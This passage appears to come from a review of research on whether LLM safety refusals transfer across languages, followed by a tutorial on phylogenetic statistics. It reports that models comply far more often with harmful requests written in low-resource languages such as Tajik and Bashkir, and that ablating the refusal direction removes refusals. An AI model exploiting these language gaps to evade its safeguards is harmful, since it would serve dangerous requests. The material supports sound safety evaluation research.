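| Addition and subtraction | 81% | 52% |
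| Addition and picking the larger number | 78% | 77% |

This is the clearest evidence that a model can match concepts between languages that have no words in common. The model needs enough relations between the concepts, such as which number is larger, to rule out wrong matches. Natural languages describe far richer relations, so the result is encouraging for the unrelated-language argument. But the two invented languages expressed exactly the same sums in training, as if every document existed in a perfect translation. Riemenschneider and Frank describe relations, shared words and translations as sources of matching, and they expect languages with little text to match less reliably.

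The addition-only models also show a weakness in a common test. Wang and colleagues found that removing the English refusal pattern stopped refusals in other languages. In the addition-only models, a similar removal ruined performance across languages even though the models had not matched the languages' numbers to each other. Such a test shows that two languages depend on the same part of a model, but not that the part represents the same thing in both. Wang and colleagues also found that the refusal patterns of different languages pointed in roughly the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a shared representation.

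Miao and colleagues reach a related conclusion about safety training. Let *g*(E) be the gradient for English, meaning the direction of change in the shared parameters that would most increase the model's error on English safety examples. Let *g*(L) be the same for another language. A small step of English training, of size η, moves against *g*(E) and changes the error in the other language by about

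−η × (*g*(E) · *g*(L))

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the other language's error falls. If they are at right angles, English training has almost no effect on the other language, however many parameters the two languages share.

### Models trained on one language each

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared nine small, separately trained models, one each for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The models had separate parameters, vocabularies and training text.

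The researchers gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and tested whether sentences that one model represents as similar are also similar in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement over the 36 pairs was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. The English-German pair scored 0.82 and the Chinese-Arabic pair scored 0.64. Agreement also persisted between English and Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, and between five larger models from different research groups.

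Related languages therefore agree more, but most of the agreement does not depend on relatedness. Distance in grammar predicted agreement better (a rank correlation of −0.64) than distance on the family tree (−0.37). These figures deserve some caution because the usual significance test treats the pairs as independent, although each language appears in eight of the 36 pairs and six of the nine languages are Indo-European.

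The representations had similar shapes but different orientations, like two maps of one city printed at different angles. The researchers used about 4,000 translated sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's representations with another's. After the rotation, the closest match to a new sentence was its correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

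They then tested whether the second model could use the rotated information. They gave the English model the text "The capital of France is", copied its internal activity at the word "France", rotated it and inserted it into the German model at the name of a different country. In 85% of such tests, the German model became more likely to answer with the inserted country's capital. Across five languages, the figure ranged from 66% to 85%. Chance is 50%, and inserting activity from the same model gave 76% to 98%. This is a fairly lenient test, because an answer can become more likely without becoming the model's first choice.

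This design removes shared parameters and tokens, and nearly all mixed-language text. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the text in the eight other main languages. But the audit could not detect translated pages, which Thompson and colleagues found to be common on the web, so two of these models may have been trained on many of the same articles in different languages.

Zhou and colleagues found strong agreement between languages without shared tokens, while Kallini and colleagues found almost no transfer. These findings are compatible if languages tend to produce internal representations of similar shape and shared tokens help to orient them the same way. A classifier trained on English representations would then fail on Spanish ones with a different orientation. In that case, a model may need only a few links to connect two languages that it already represents similarly,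 and safety training could transfer well between unrelated languages while still depending on those links.

### Learning the format of a task

When training does transfer to unrelated languages, the model may have learned something simpler than a concept. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) trained seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, each with four possible answers. They tested the models in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and in Japanese, Korean and French.

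Two of the models improved a great deal in every language. GPT-OSS-120B gained an average of 36 percentage points in the Semitic languages and 31 in the others. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained 31 and 13 points, but it had started at 41% in the Semitic languages and 76% in the others, so it had more room to improve in the Semitic languages. The other five models, most of which had done well from the start, hardly changed. After an adjustment for starting accuracy, the Semitic languages gained about 8 points less than the others. That estimate rests on only six languages, so it is better evidence against a large Semitic advantage than for a disadvantage.

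Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the two models the test's single-digit answer format. The same models gained about as much without any Arabic training when the researchers let them reason before answering.

Safety training also teaches a format, such as opening refusals with an apology. A model could carry that habit into Korean without being able to tell which Korean requests are harmful. Tests with harmless Korean requests can expose this, because such a model may refuse them too.

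### Refusal in weakly linked languages

Ivanova translated Wang and colleagues' prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model. The resource class in the next table is a standard measure of how much data and how many tools exist for a language, from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

| Language | Family | Script | Resource class | Harmful-compliance rate |
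|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Indo-European (Slavic) | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Turkic | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Indo-European (Iranian) | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% |

Language family predicts these rates poorly, as the result for Tajik shows. Script does little better, because Belarusian and Tajik both use Cyrillic but differ by 67 points. The number of speakers doesn't explain the order either, since Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian has about 5 million.

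Resource class fits best, since the rate rises with every step down the scale. If class and rate were unrelated, the five rates would follow the classes this closely only one time in sixty. But testing several explanations on five languages makes it more likely that at least one will fit by chance.

Links to a larger language could also account for much of the pattern. Belarusian is very close to Russian and uses nearly the same alphabet, so a model can apply much of what it learned from Russian text. Tajik shares few tokens with its close relative Farsi because their alphabets differ, and Bashkir shares little with Russian beyond its alphabet and loanwords. Belarusian would be expected to do best of the three under either explanation, resources or links to Russian, so these data cannot separate the two. Results for Farsi, or for Tajik rewritten in the Arabic alphabet, would help distinguish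 them.

Some of the high rates may also reflect the model's confusion. Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, even if it was useless. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but only 16% of attacks succeeded by a separate measure. The gap could be wider in Tajik and Bashkir, which the model probably handles worse. Ivanova also checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir.

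The languages shared the model's internal representation of refusal to different degrees. Removing the English refusal pattern made the model comply with at least 97% of harmful requests in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Belarusian pattern worked nearly as well. Removing the Bashkir pattern had almost no effect on English, where compliance reached only 5.9%. The paper's figures show a partial effect from removing the Tajik pattern, which raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, although Ivanova describes this pattern as ineffective too.

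Strengthening the English pattern instead cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore use its English refusal mechanism in these languages to some extent, but harmful requests written in them rarely trigger it.

The weak patterns from Bashkir and Tajik are harder to interpret. The model refused only about a tenth of the harmful requests in these languages, so there were few clear refusals to extract a pattern from. The main analysis also covered one layer of the network, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one several layers later. All of these results come from a single model.

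### Refusing and failing to understand

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to separate safety from comprehension. They gave ten models harmful requests along with the address of a web page that would help fulfil them. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse the request. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% of those in six other languages.

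The next table gives the averages for the four commercial models.

| Language of the request | Opened the page |
|---|---|
| English | 39.1% |
| Hindi | 43.4% |
| Chinese | 44.0% |
| Swahili | 55.0% |
| Igbo | 73.3% |
| Lao | 75.9% |
| Haitian Creole | 79.5% |

Haitian Creole uses the Latin alphabet and takes most of its vocabulary from French, yet the models were least cautious in it. In Chinese, which is unrelated to English and uses a different script, they behaved almost as they did in English. Like the results for Tajik, this suggests that inherited vocabulary and a familiar script offer little protection in a language with little text. But opening a page is only a first step towards harm. Nawal and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effects of script, grammar and safety-training language coverage in their data.

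The differences were much smaller in some models. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, opened the page for 34.1% of requests in English and 35.4% in Haitian Creole. Its highest rate was 47.0%, in Chinese. Weakly linked languages do not always get weaker protection, although this model was not especially cautious in any language.

Small models can look safe because they fail to understand requests. Llama 3.2 3B opened the page for 64.2% of English requests and 98.0% of Swahili ones. But once it opened the page, its answers were harmful 40.0% of the time in English and only 10.8% in Swahili. In a separate check, the four smallest models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four languages with the least text.

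Nawal and colleagues also used an automated judge to sort the harmless answers. When the small models had to reply in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their harmless answers were real refusals. Another 79.2% were unusable or cited trouble with the language. In the commercial models, 77% to 91% of the harmless answers were real refusals, depending on the language.

The choice of measure therefore matters most in the languages where models are weakest. A garbled answer in Tajik is unsafe under Ivanova's definition but would be safe under Nawal and colleagues' harmfulness score. Comparisons between strong and weak languages need a third category for answers that show the model did not understand.

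### Literal translations and local requests

Most tests outside English use translated prompts, which may miss local dangers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English is unlikely to include such a case.

Oppong and colleagues compared translated and local versions of the same harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated the questions from English, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then rewrote each question to suit local life and ways of speaking while keeping the harmful intent.

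To see whether a model registered the harm, the researchers compared its average internal activity on harmful and safe prompts. Let *r*(E) be the difference between the two averages in English and *r*(L) the difference in another language. The share of the English refusal signal that remains in the other language is

(*r*(E) · *r*(L)) / (*r*(E) · *r*(E))

A negative share means harmful prompts moved the model's activity away from refusal. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for literal translations and the second is for local versions.

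| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

The signal was weaker for the local version in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the difference never exceeded about three points. Language and model mattered far more. The probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was also similar, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for local ones.

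The models showed little protection against the literal translations, so local wording could not weaken it much. These results therefore do not show that translated tests are a good substitute for local ones. A fair comparison requires a language in which a model reliably refuses literal translations.

Such a language would also help interpret the low percentages, because it would show how much of the English signal remains when refusal works well. Oppong and colleagues say that no open model of this size provides a suitable control, because developers have not trained these models for safety in African languages. But the control need not be one of those languages. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 94% of harmful requests in Arabic, which belongs to the same family as Hausa and Amharic.

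Poor comprehension complicates this study as well. Native speakers who read the models' answers found copied prompts and stray Bible verses in Twi, and corrupted script in Amharic. In one Swahili example, however, Mistral gave a fluent, harmful answer, so poor comprehension does not explain its failure to refuse.

Even the local prompts share an English source because the speakers started from translations of the same questions. Having speakers of each language write prompts from scratch would remove that link, but it would make it harder to tell whether a difference between two languages comes from the model or from the questions.

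## How do phylogenetic models correct for shared ancestry?

Researchers have to build a new model to remove a link between languages. With only results from finished models, they can instead estimate how much similarity the links produce and adjust for it. Phylogenetic control does this for shared ancestry, using a family tree to estimate how similar related languages should be. Biologists developed these methods to compare species, and linguists have since applied them to grammar and sounds, so the best evidence of how well they work for languages comes from linguistics.

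### Family intercepts

The simplest correction adds a family effect to the statistical model:

score of a language = overall average + effect of its family + the language's own deviation

The family effects vary around zero with a variance of σ_f², and the languages' own deviations with a variance of σ_l². Statisticians call the family effects random intercepts, because the model treats them as random draws from a wider population of families. Two languages in the same family share its effect, so their correlation is

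r = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_l²)

This is the r in the formulas for effective sample size, but the researcher estimates it from the data instead of assuming it. Jäger fitted such a model to the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds in 1,182 languages, and his variances imply an r of about 0.5 for one trait and 0.6 for the other. The estimated averages of both traits also fell by a third to a half of a standard deviation, because the model gave less weight to languages from large families and more to isolates.

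The model attributes part of the gap between a family's average and the overall average to the family, and the rest to the individual languages. For a family with m languages in the sample, the family's share is mr/(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between languages in the same family. At r = 0.5, this share is 89% for the eight Indo-European languages in Wang and colleagues' refusal study. It is only 50% for Niger-Congo, because Yoruba is its only language in the sample, and one unusual result is weak evidence about the rest of the family.

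Family intercepts, like the simple formula for effective sample size, treat all members of a family as equally similar. They also assume that the languages in one family are as closely related as those in any other. Jäger counters that the Mongolic languages began to diverge 700 to 800 years ago, and the Afroasiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago.

### From a tree to a matrix

A tree with branch lengths can represent both kinds of difference. Suppose a trait changes in small random steps as a language develops, a process known as Brownian motion. Two related languages share every change from before they split, and change independently afterwards. If all the languages are equally far from the root of the tree, the correlation between two of them is the fraction of that distance they share. It is high for Spanish and Portuguese, lower for Spanish and Greek, and zero for languages with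 no known common ancestor.

Researchers enter these values in a covariance matrix, V, with one row and one column for each language. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), in *Statistical bias control in typology*, built one from Glottolog's classification, which has no branch lengths, so they counted the branching points that each pair of languages shares. In their matrix, Italian, French and Spanish have values of 0.90 or 0.91 with one another and 0.67 with German or Hindustani (Hindi and Urdu). Unrelated languages have a value of 0.

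The matrix V reflects only shared descent. It places Spanish as close to Hindustani as to German, although Spanish and German share an alphabet and many international words. A language model may therefore treat two languages as more alike, or less alike, than V implies.

### A weighted average of three languages

Generalized least squares is a form of regression that uses V to decide how much each score should count:

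b = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹y

Here y is the list of scores, and X is a table with a column of ones for the average and a column for each possible cause, such as the amount of training text. The result, b, contains estimates of the average and of each cause's effect. X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and V⁻¹ is the inverse of V. If all languages are independent and equally variable, V has no effect on b and the formula becomes ordinary regression.

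Take three invented scores on a safety test: 70 in Spanish, 68 in Portuguese and 40 in Korean. Suppose that the correlation between Spanish and Portuguese is 0.8 and that Korean is independent of both. V is then:

| | Spanish | Portuguese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plain mean is 59.3. To estimate only an average, X is a single column of ones, and each language's weight is the sum of its row in V⁻¹. This is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.556, for Spanish and for Portuguese, and 1 for Korean. The weighted mean is

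(0.556 × 70 + 0.556 × 68 + 1 × 40) / 2.11 = 55.3

The weights add up to 2.1, which is the effective sample size.

The simpler formula for families gives the same total, with Spanish and Portuguese together counting as 1.11 languages and Korean as one. The weighted mean is therefore slightly closer to the pair's average of 69 than to Korean's 40.

For these three languages alone, 59.3 is the correct average. The weighted mean instead estimates the score to expect in a language from another family. It also depends heavily on the Korean score, which has 47% of the weight. If a poor translation lowered that score by ten points, the plain mean would fall by 3.3 points and the weighted mean by 4.7.

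### Close relatives are useful for comparisons

Adding Portuguese to an average that already includes Spanish provides little new information, but comparing the two is very useful for studying what makes languages differ. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever the two languages share. If each score has a variance of 1 and the Spanish and Portuguese scores have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4. If the Spanish and Korean scores are uncorrelated, their difference has a variance of 2, five times as large.

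Sister-pair comparison, one of the remedies Bromham recommends for Galton's problem, compares close relatives that differ in the trait of interest. A researcher who suspects that script affects refusal could compare Hindi with Urdu, Farsi with Tajik, and other closely related pairs that use different scripts. The differences within each pair arose after its two languages split, so pairs from the same family can count as separate tests as long as the paths connecting the members of each pair on the tree don't overlap. The method needs no branch lengths, but suitable pairs are scarce. If the researcher only counts which member of each pair does better, fewer than six pairs can't give a result that is significant at the 5% level, even if every pair agrees.

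In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein extended this idea to whole trees with a method called independent contrasts. The method compares two sister languages, replaces them with an estimate of their ancestor, and repeats until it reaches the root. It divides each difference by its expected size so that recent and ancient splits are comparable. The three invented scores give a contrast of 2 points between Spanish and Portuguese and one of 29 points between their estimated ancestor (69) and Korean. In general, n languages give n − 1 contrasts. If traits change by Brownian motion, a regression on the contrasts gives the same effect estimate as generalized least squares.

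### How much the tree matters

Brownian motion may be a poor description of how refusal varies. Developers and training data shape refusal, and two sister languages may have very different amounts of text. Pagel's lambda, named after the biologist Mark Pagel, allows for this by multiplying every correlation between different languages by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the tree has no influence. At λ = 1, it has its full influence. In the three-language example:

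| λ | Correlation of Spanish and Portuguese | Weighted mean | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 55.3 | 2.1 |

The researcher normally chooses the λ that makes the observed scores most probable. In a regression, λ reflects the similarity between related languages that remains after accounting for the other predictors. If, after that adjustment, Hindi and Urdu had refusal scores no more alike than those of Hindi and Korean, and the same held for other related languages, λ would be close to zero. Estimating λ therefore directly tests the objection that ancestry has nothing to do with how a language model behaves. But with only a dozen languages, the estimate is very uncertain, and a value near zero does not rule out a substantial effect of ancestry.

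The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process changes the shape of the relationship as well as its strength. Jäger describes it as a random walk on a leash: the trait drifts at random, but a restoring force pulls it back towards a long-term average. The covariance between languages i and j is

(σ² / 2α) × e^(−α × t_ij)

where σ sets the size of the random changes, α is the strength of the pull, and t_ij is the length of the path between the two languages on the tree. Dividing by the variance, σ²/2α, leaves a correlation of e^(−α × t_ij), which shrinks by the same factor with every further unit of distance. If two languages one unit apart have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.41 at four units and 0.11 at ten. With a strong pull, only close relatives resemble each other, because the effects of older ancestors have faded.

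The strength of the pull differs between traits. In Jäger's analysis of word structure and word order, the correlation between languages halves at a distance of about 5 typical branches for the use of prefixes or suffixes, and at about 14 for the choice between prepositions and postpositions. So a value of α estimated from grammar can't simply be reused for refusal, and a value from one model's refusals may not suit another model's toxicity.

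### One pattern dissolves and another survives

Jäger applies these corrections in two case studies. The first concerns a reported link between how many people speak a language and how many distinct sounds it has. The second concerns the linguist Joseph Greenberg's proposal that languages that use only suffixes, such as "-ed" in "walked", have postpositions, which follow the noun, while languages that use only prefixes, such as "un-", have prepositions, which precede it.

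Jäger tested a graded version of Greenberg's proposal. In his sample, 21% of the 214 languages that rely strongly on suffixes have prepositions, compared with 92% of the 36 that rely strongly on prefixes.

He analysed each pattern in three ways. The first treated all languages as independent. The second used family intercepts and estimated separate correlations between families and among the languages within them. The third placed the languages on a tree and let both traits change along its branches by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, to test whether a change in one trait tends to accompany a change in the other. He kept the family intercepts in this third analysis because the tree is unreliable above the level of families. The brackets in the table contain 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

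| Correlation | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| All languages independent | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) |
| Family intercepts, between families | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) |
| Family intercepts, within families | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
| Tree, between families | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) |
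| Tree, changes along the branches | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |

Language families with many speakers per language also tend to have many sounds per language, but when one language in a family gains speakers relative to its sisters, it doesn't tend to gain sounds. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably geography combined with accidents of history, produced the correlation across families.

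He also argues that the lack of a link along the branches essentially rules out a direct cause. That may be too strong, because the population figures are modern. Conquest and migration can change the number of speakers within a few generations, while sounds may respond more slowly, so recent population changes could hide a gradual effect. The result does show that the 1,182 languages were much weaker evidence than the original correlation of 0.39 made them appear.

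Phylogenetic control can confirm a pattern as well as eliminate one. The link between prefixes and prepositions is weaker along the branches of the tree than in the raw data, but its interval excludes zero. Family intercepts alone could not establish this link, since their interval for languages within a family runs from −0.67 to 0.98, which includes zero. The tree could because it also uses the structure inside each family.

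However, most of the improvement in fit came from the simpler correction, family intercepts. Jäger compared the models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. The log Bayes factor favoring the tree model over the independent model was 752 for speakers and sounds and 196 for prefixes and prepositions. Family intercepts alone achieved 82% of the first gain and 86% of the second. The remaining difference is still decisive, but a study without a good tree loses much less fit with family intercepts than with no correction.

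### A test of 191 grammatical universals

Two case studies are too few to show how often a correction changes the conclusion. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 claims that languages with one grammatical feature tend to have another. They took the claims from an archive of proposed universals and the data from Grambank, a database of grammar. They used an average of 1,653 languages per test.

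| Analysis | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| No control for ancestry or location | 174 of 191 (91%) |
| Control for the tree and for geographical location | 89 of 191 (47%) |
| Additional support from a test of co-evolution | 60 of 191 (31%) |

The co-evolution test compares two accounts of how a pair of features changed along the tree. In one, each feature changes at its own rates. In the other, the rates for one feature depend on whether the language has the other. For example, languages that put the noun before a numeral also tend to put it before an adjective. If the two orders are connected, languages with only one of them should be likely to gain the other or lose the one they have. Verkerk and colleagues accepted a claim only if the second account fit the data much better.

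Of the 30 hierarchical claims, such as "no language has a dual unless it has a plural" (a dual is a form for exactly two things), 24 passed every test. Of the 65 claims that connect one word order with another, 24 passed, and of the 72 that connect word order with some other part of grammar, only 8 did.

Verkerk and colleagues conclude that many proposed universals are artifacts of similarity between related or neighbouring languages. The drop from 174 to 89 supported claims is strong evidence that uncorrected tests accept far too many claims. The other 85 aren't necessarily false, because correcting for dependence widens the intervals and can also remove support for a real but modest effect. If none of the 191 claims were true, about ten would still pass a 95% test by chance, which is a good reason for the further test.

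Many of the best-supported claims date from the 1960s and 1970s, when linguists worked with small samples that often favoured Europe and Asia. Verkerk and colleagues found no connection between a claim's later success and the size or geographical bias of its original sample. This complicates the case for careful sampling. A claim based on a poor sample can turn out to be true, but linguists can't tell from the sample which claims will.

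The surviving patterns also resemble the evidence that the unrelated-language argument needs. Some families show a pattern much more than others, but the best-supported combinations arose repeatedly in different families and regions. Verkerk and colleagues suggest that common pressures on human thought and communication may be responsible, but add that comparing languages cannot identify those pressures. Comparing languages likewise cannot show that refusal transfers because of something language-independent in the model.

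### Why contact needs its own term

Jäger found support for Greenberg's proposal about prefixes and prepositions, but it did badly in tests by Verkerk and colleagues. Their tests used different data, examined a yes-or-no rule rather than the graded tendency Jäger tested, and, unlike Jäger's analysis, controlled for location. It is not clear which difference matters most, but other evidence suggests that location could be important.

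Guzmán Naranjo and Becker used 780 languages to examine a related claim, that languages that put the object before the verb, as Japanese does, seem to have a stronger tendency to use suffixes than languages that put the verb before the object, as English does. The effect was large without any correction, and still clear with intercepts for language families and six continent-sized regions. When they replaced these intercepts with a phylogenetic tree and a more detailed model of location, little or no effect remained.

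Contact between languages can apparently outweigh ancestry. All 43 languages in the sample from Pama-Nyungan, the family that covers most of Australia, rely strongly on suffixes. A tree alone would predict suffixes for Yanyuwa, another member of the family, but it comes from the north, where neighboring languages have many prefixes, and it uses prefixes too. More broadly, Graff and colleagues (2026) found in *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity* that language structure varied less where people were genetically more diverse, after adjusting for ancestry, geography and environment. They attribute this to contact and migration, which mix populations and make their languages more alike.

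Guzmán Naranjo and Becker represented contact with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical surface over the map. It makes nearby languages similar and lets the similarity fade with distance. The covariance between two languages at distance d is

s² × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where s sets the strength of the effect and ℓ its reach. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at twice that distance and 0.01 at three times. The researcher estimates s and ℓ from the data. The combined model adds the two sources of similarity to each language's own variation:

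total covariance = σ_t² × V(tree) + σ_m² × V(map) + σ_e² × I

The three variances state how much each part contributes, and I is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Intercepts for whole continents are a poor substitute because they treat Iceland and Vietnam, which are both in Eurasia, as equally close to Thailand. The next table shows how much worse Guzmán Naranjo and Becker's simpler models were than their full model at predicting languages left out of the analysis. The scale is logarithmic, with the full model at 0. All the models include verb-object order.

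| Controls in the model | Loss of predictive score |
|---|---|
| Tree and map | 0 |
| Tree only | 15.9 |
| Family intercepts and map | 16.1 |
| Family and continent intercepts | 55.7 |
| Map only | 72.9 |

Removing the map worsened the model about as much as replacing the tree with family intercepts. Adding continents to a model with family intercepts made almost no difference. Related languages are often spoken near each other, so the tree and the map overlap. If a researcher leaves one out, the other can absorb part of its effect. That makes it hard to say how much of a similarity is due to descent and how much to contact.

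The paper also reports accuracy, but the predictive scores are a better reason to prefer the full model. The full model identified the right category out of five for 50% of languages, compared with 47% for the model with family and continent intercepts and 20% for the one without controls. Always guessing "strongly suffixing" would be right for 379 of the 780 languages, or 49%.

Geographic distance is only a rough guide to contact between languages, especially for a language model. Japanese has borrowed English words from across an ocean, and web pages mix languages whose speakers live far apart. Researchers could use the same formula with another measure of similarity, such as the share of tokens that two languages have in common.

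### Trees and their errors

A phylogenetic correction also depends on the tree it uses. Historical linguists' hand-drawn trees are the most reliable, but they usually lack branch lengths. They also leave many groupings unresolved, because linguists accept a subgroup only when they can show that its members share an innovation. Computational linguists build more detailed trees from lists of basic words. Many of these trees rely on experts to identify cognates, which by definition exist only within a family, so such trees can't connect one family to another.

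Jäger avoided this limit by having a program compare the words for 105 basic concepts directly, and obtained a tree of 3,399 languages. Of the 84 families with at least four languages in the tree, 59 formed a single complete branch. The tree splits Afroasiatic into seven groups and Atlantic-Congo, the largest part of Niger-Congo, into five. It separates Armenian from the other Indo-European languages and makes Greek the closest relative of Germanic, which is probably wrong. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) compared several automatic methods and found that they recovered families about equally well but arranged the languages within them differently.

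The branches that connect different families are the least reliable, because resemblances between languages such as Korean and Spanish could come from borrowing or chance. Jäger uses his tree as a model of how similar languages should be, based on their core vocabulary, and doesn't claim that it is a faithful history. This may suit research on language models, since shared words are one of the links between languages that matter there. But the word lists ignore spelling, so Tajik and Farsi would be close on such a tree even though a language model processes them in different alphabets.

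Researchers can check whether errors in the tree affect their results. *Global language diversification is linked to socio-ecology and threat status* (Bouckaert and colleagues, 2022) combines existing knowledge of language history with estimates of its uncertainty to produce a large set of plausible global trees covering 6,635 languages. Verkerk and colleagues repeated their analysis on 100 of these trees. When they replaced the trees with a simple control for language family, 67 of the 89 supported claims still had support, and the estimated effects from the two methods correlated at 0.93. Their main finding therefore doesn't depend on the details of one tree, although the verdict on about a quarter of the supported claims depends on the method.

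### Isolates and small samples

Isolates such as Basque are valuable because they are independent of every other language on the tree, but they are difficult to model. When a family has only one language, the data can't separate the family's effect from the language's own peculiarities, so the model has to use a value of r estimated from larger families. In Guzmán Naranjo and Becker's analysis, the effects for isolates could vary so freely that the model began to fit noise, and they had to restrict the size of the tree effects in advance. Verkerk and colleagues' simple control for family left isolates out because it included only families with at least five languages.

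These models treat a language as an isolate when the sample includes none of its relatives. This is true of all six non-Indo-European languages in Wang and colleagues' study of refusal, so any estimate of r has to come from the Indo-European languages. If Niger-Congo languages differ more from one another than Indo-European languages do, the correction will be wrong for Yoruba, and no one will be able to detect the error from the data.

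Having few language families also limits comparisons between them. Ané found small effective sample sizes for estimating whether one branch of a tree has shifted from the rest, and concluded that researchers can reliably detect only large shifts. The same limit applies to testing whether models are safer in Indo-European languages than in others.

The relationship between two traits may also differ from family to family. For example, grammatical similarity to English could help transfer in Indo-European languages and make no difference elsewhere. A model can allow for this with random slopes, which let the strength of an effect vary by family. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker tried to add such slopes to their tree model, but stopped the run after a month on a large server, when it was 30% complete. Models for small alignment studies would run much faster, but these studies rarely have enough languages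 in each family to estimate separate slopes.

These methods work much better with uneven samples than with small ones. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker added ten copies each of ten Indo-European languages, including Italian, Swedish and Welsh, to their 780 languages. The estimates hardly changed, because the tree showed that the copies contained little new information. But their estimates became very unstable when they used random samples of only 100 languages, and the largest refusal experiment so far, by Neuwinger and colleagues, tested 60 languages.

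## How should a study of alignment transfer choose and analyse its languages?

The choice of languages matters more than the analysis, because a statistical correction can reduce the weight of a tenth Indo-European language but can't supply results for a Dravidian language that nobody tested. Which languages to choose depends on the claim. Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, argued that anyone who claims language independence should say over which set of languages. The sample should differ depending on whether that set is every language now spoken, every language with an established writing system, or every language with at least a certain number of speakers.

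### What researchers have meant by "diverse"

Most studies of language technology don't name such a set but describe their languages as "typologically diverse", meaning varied in structure. In *What is “Typological Diversity” in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) found 110 papers that made this claim, with no common definition. Many papers gave no justification, some counted language families, and others compared structural features, usually after choosing the languages. Four did not name their languages. The least varied selection was English, French and Spanish.

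The median paper used 11 languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than 55 papers, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten. Larger samples were not much more varied, and beyond about 40 languages, additional ones contributed hardly any new structural features. This is because researchers tend to add languages that already have datasets, and these are mostly similar to the languages already in the sample.

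Unequal groups distort averages here, as they did in *Average Is Not Enough*. Ploeger and colleagues regrouped the results of XTREME-R, a popular multilingual benchmark, by how much each language relies on prefixes or suffixes, and gave each group equal weight. On a test of matching translated sentences, one model's average fell from 77.3 to 64.9. Part of this drop comes from two groups with only one language each. On some question-answering tests the average barely moved or rose, so the regrouping doesn't give a reliable corrected figure.

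### Why one language per family is not enough

Languages from different families can be structurally alike, so taking one language from each family does not guarantee a structurally varied sample. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, using the grammar database Grambank. For each language, they looked for the one that shares the most features with it. In 32% of cases, this closest match belonged to another family. Isolates raise the figure because they have no relatives to match, but the similarity across families is still clear.

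Their alternative is to measure the structural distance between every pair of languages and use these distances to choose a sample. Both methods begin with the language farthest from all the others and then add one language at a time. MaxSum adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already chosen, which favours extreme cases. MaxMin adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample is farthest away, which prevents any two from being very similar.

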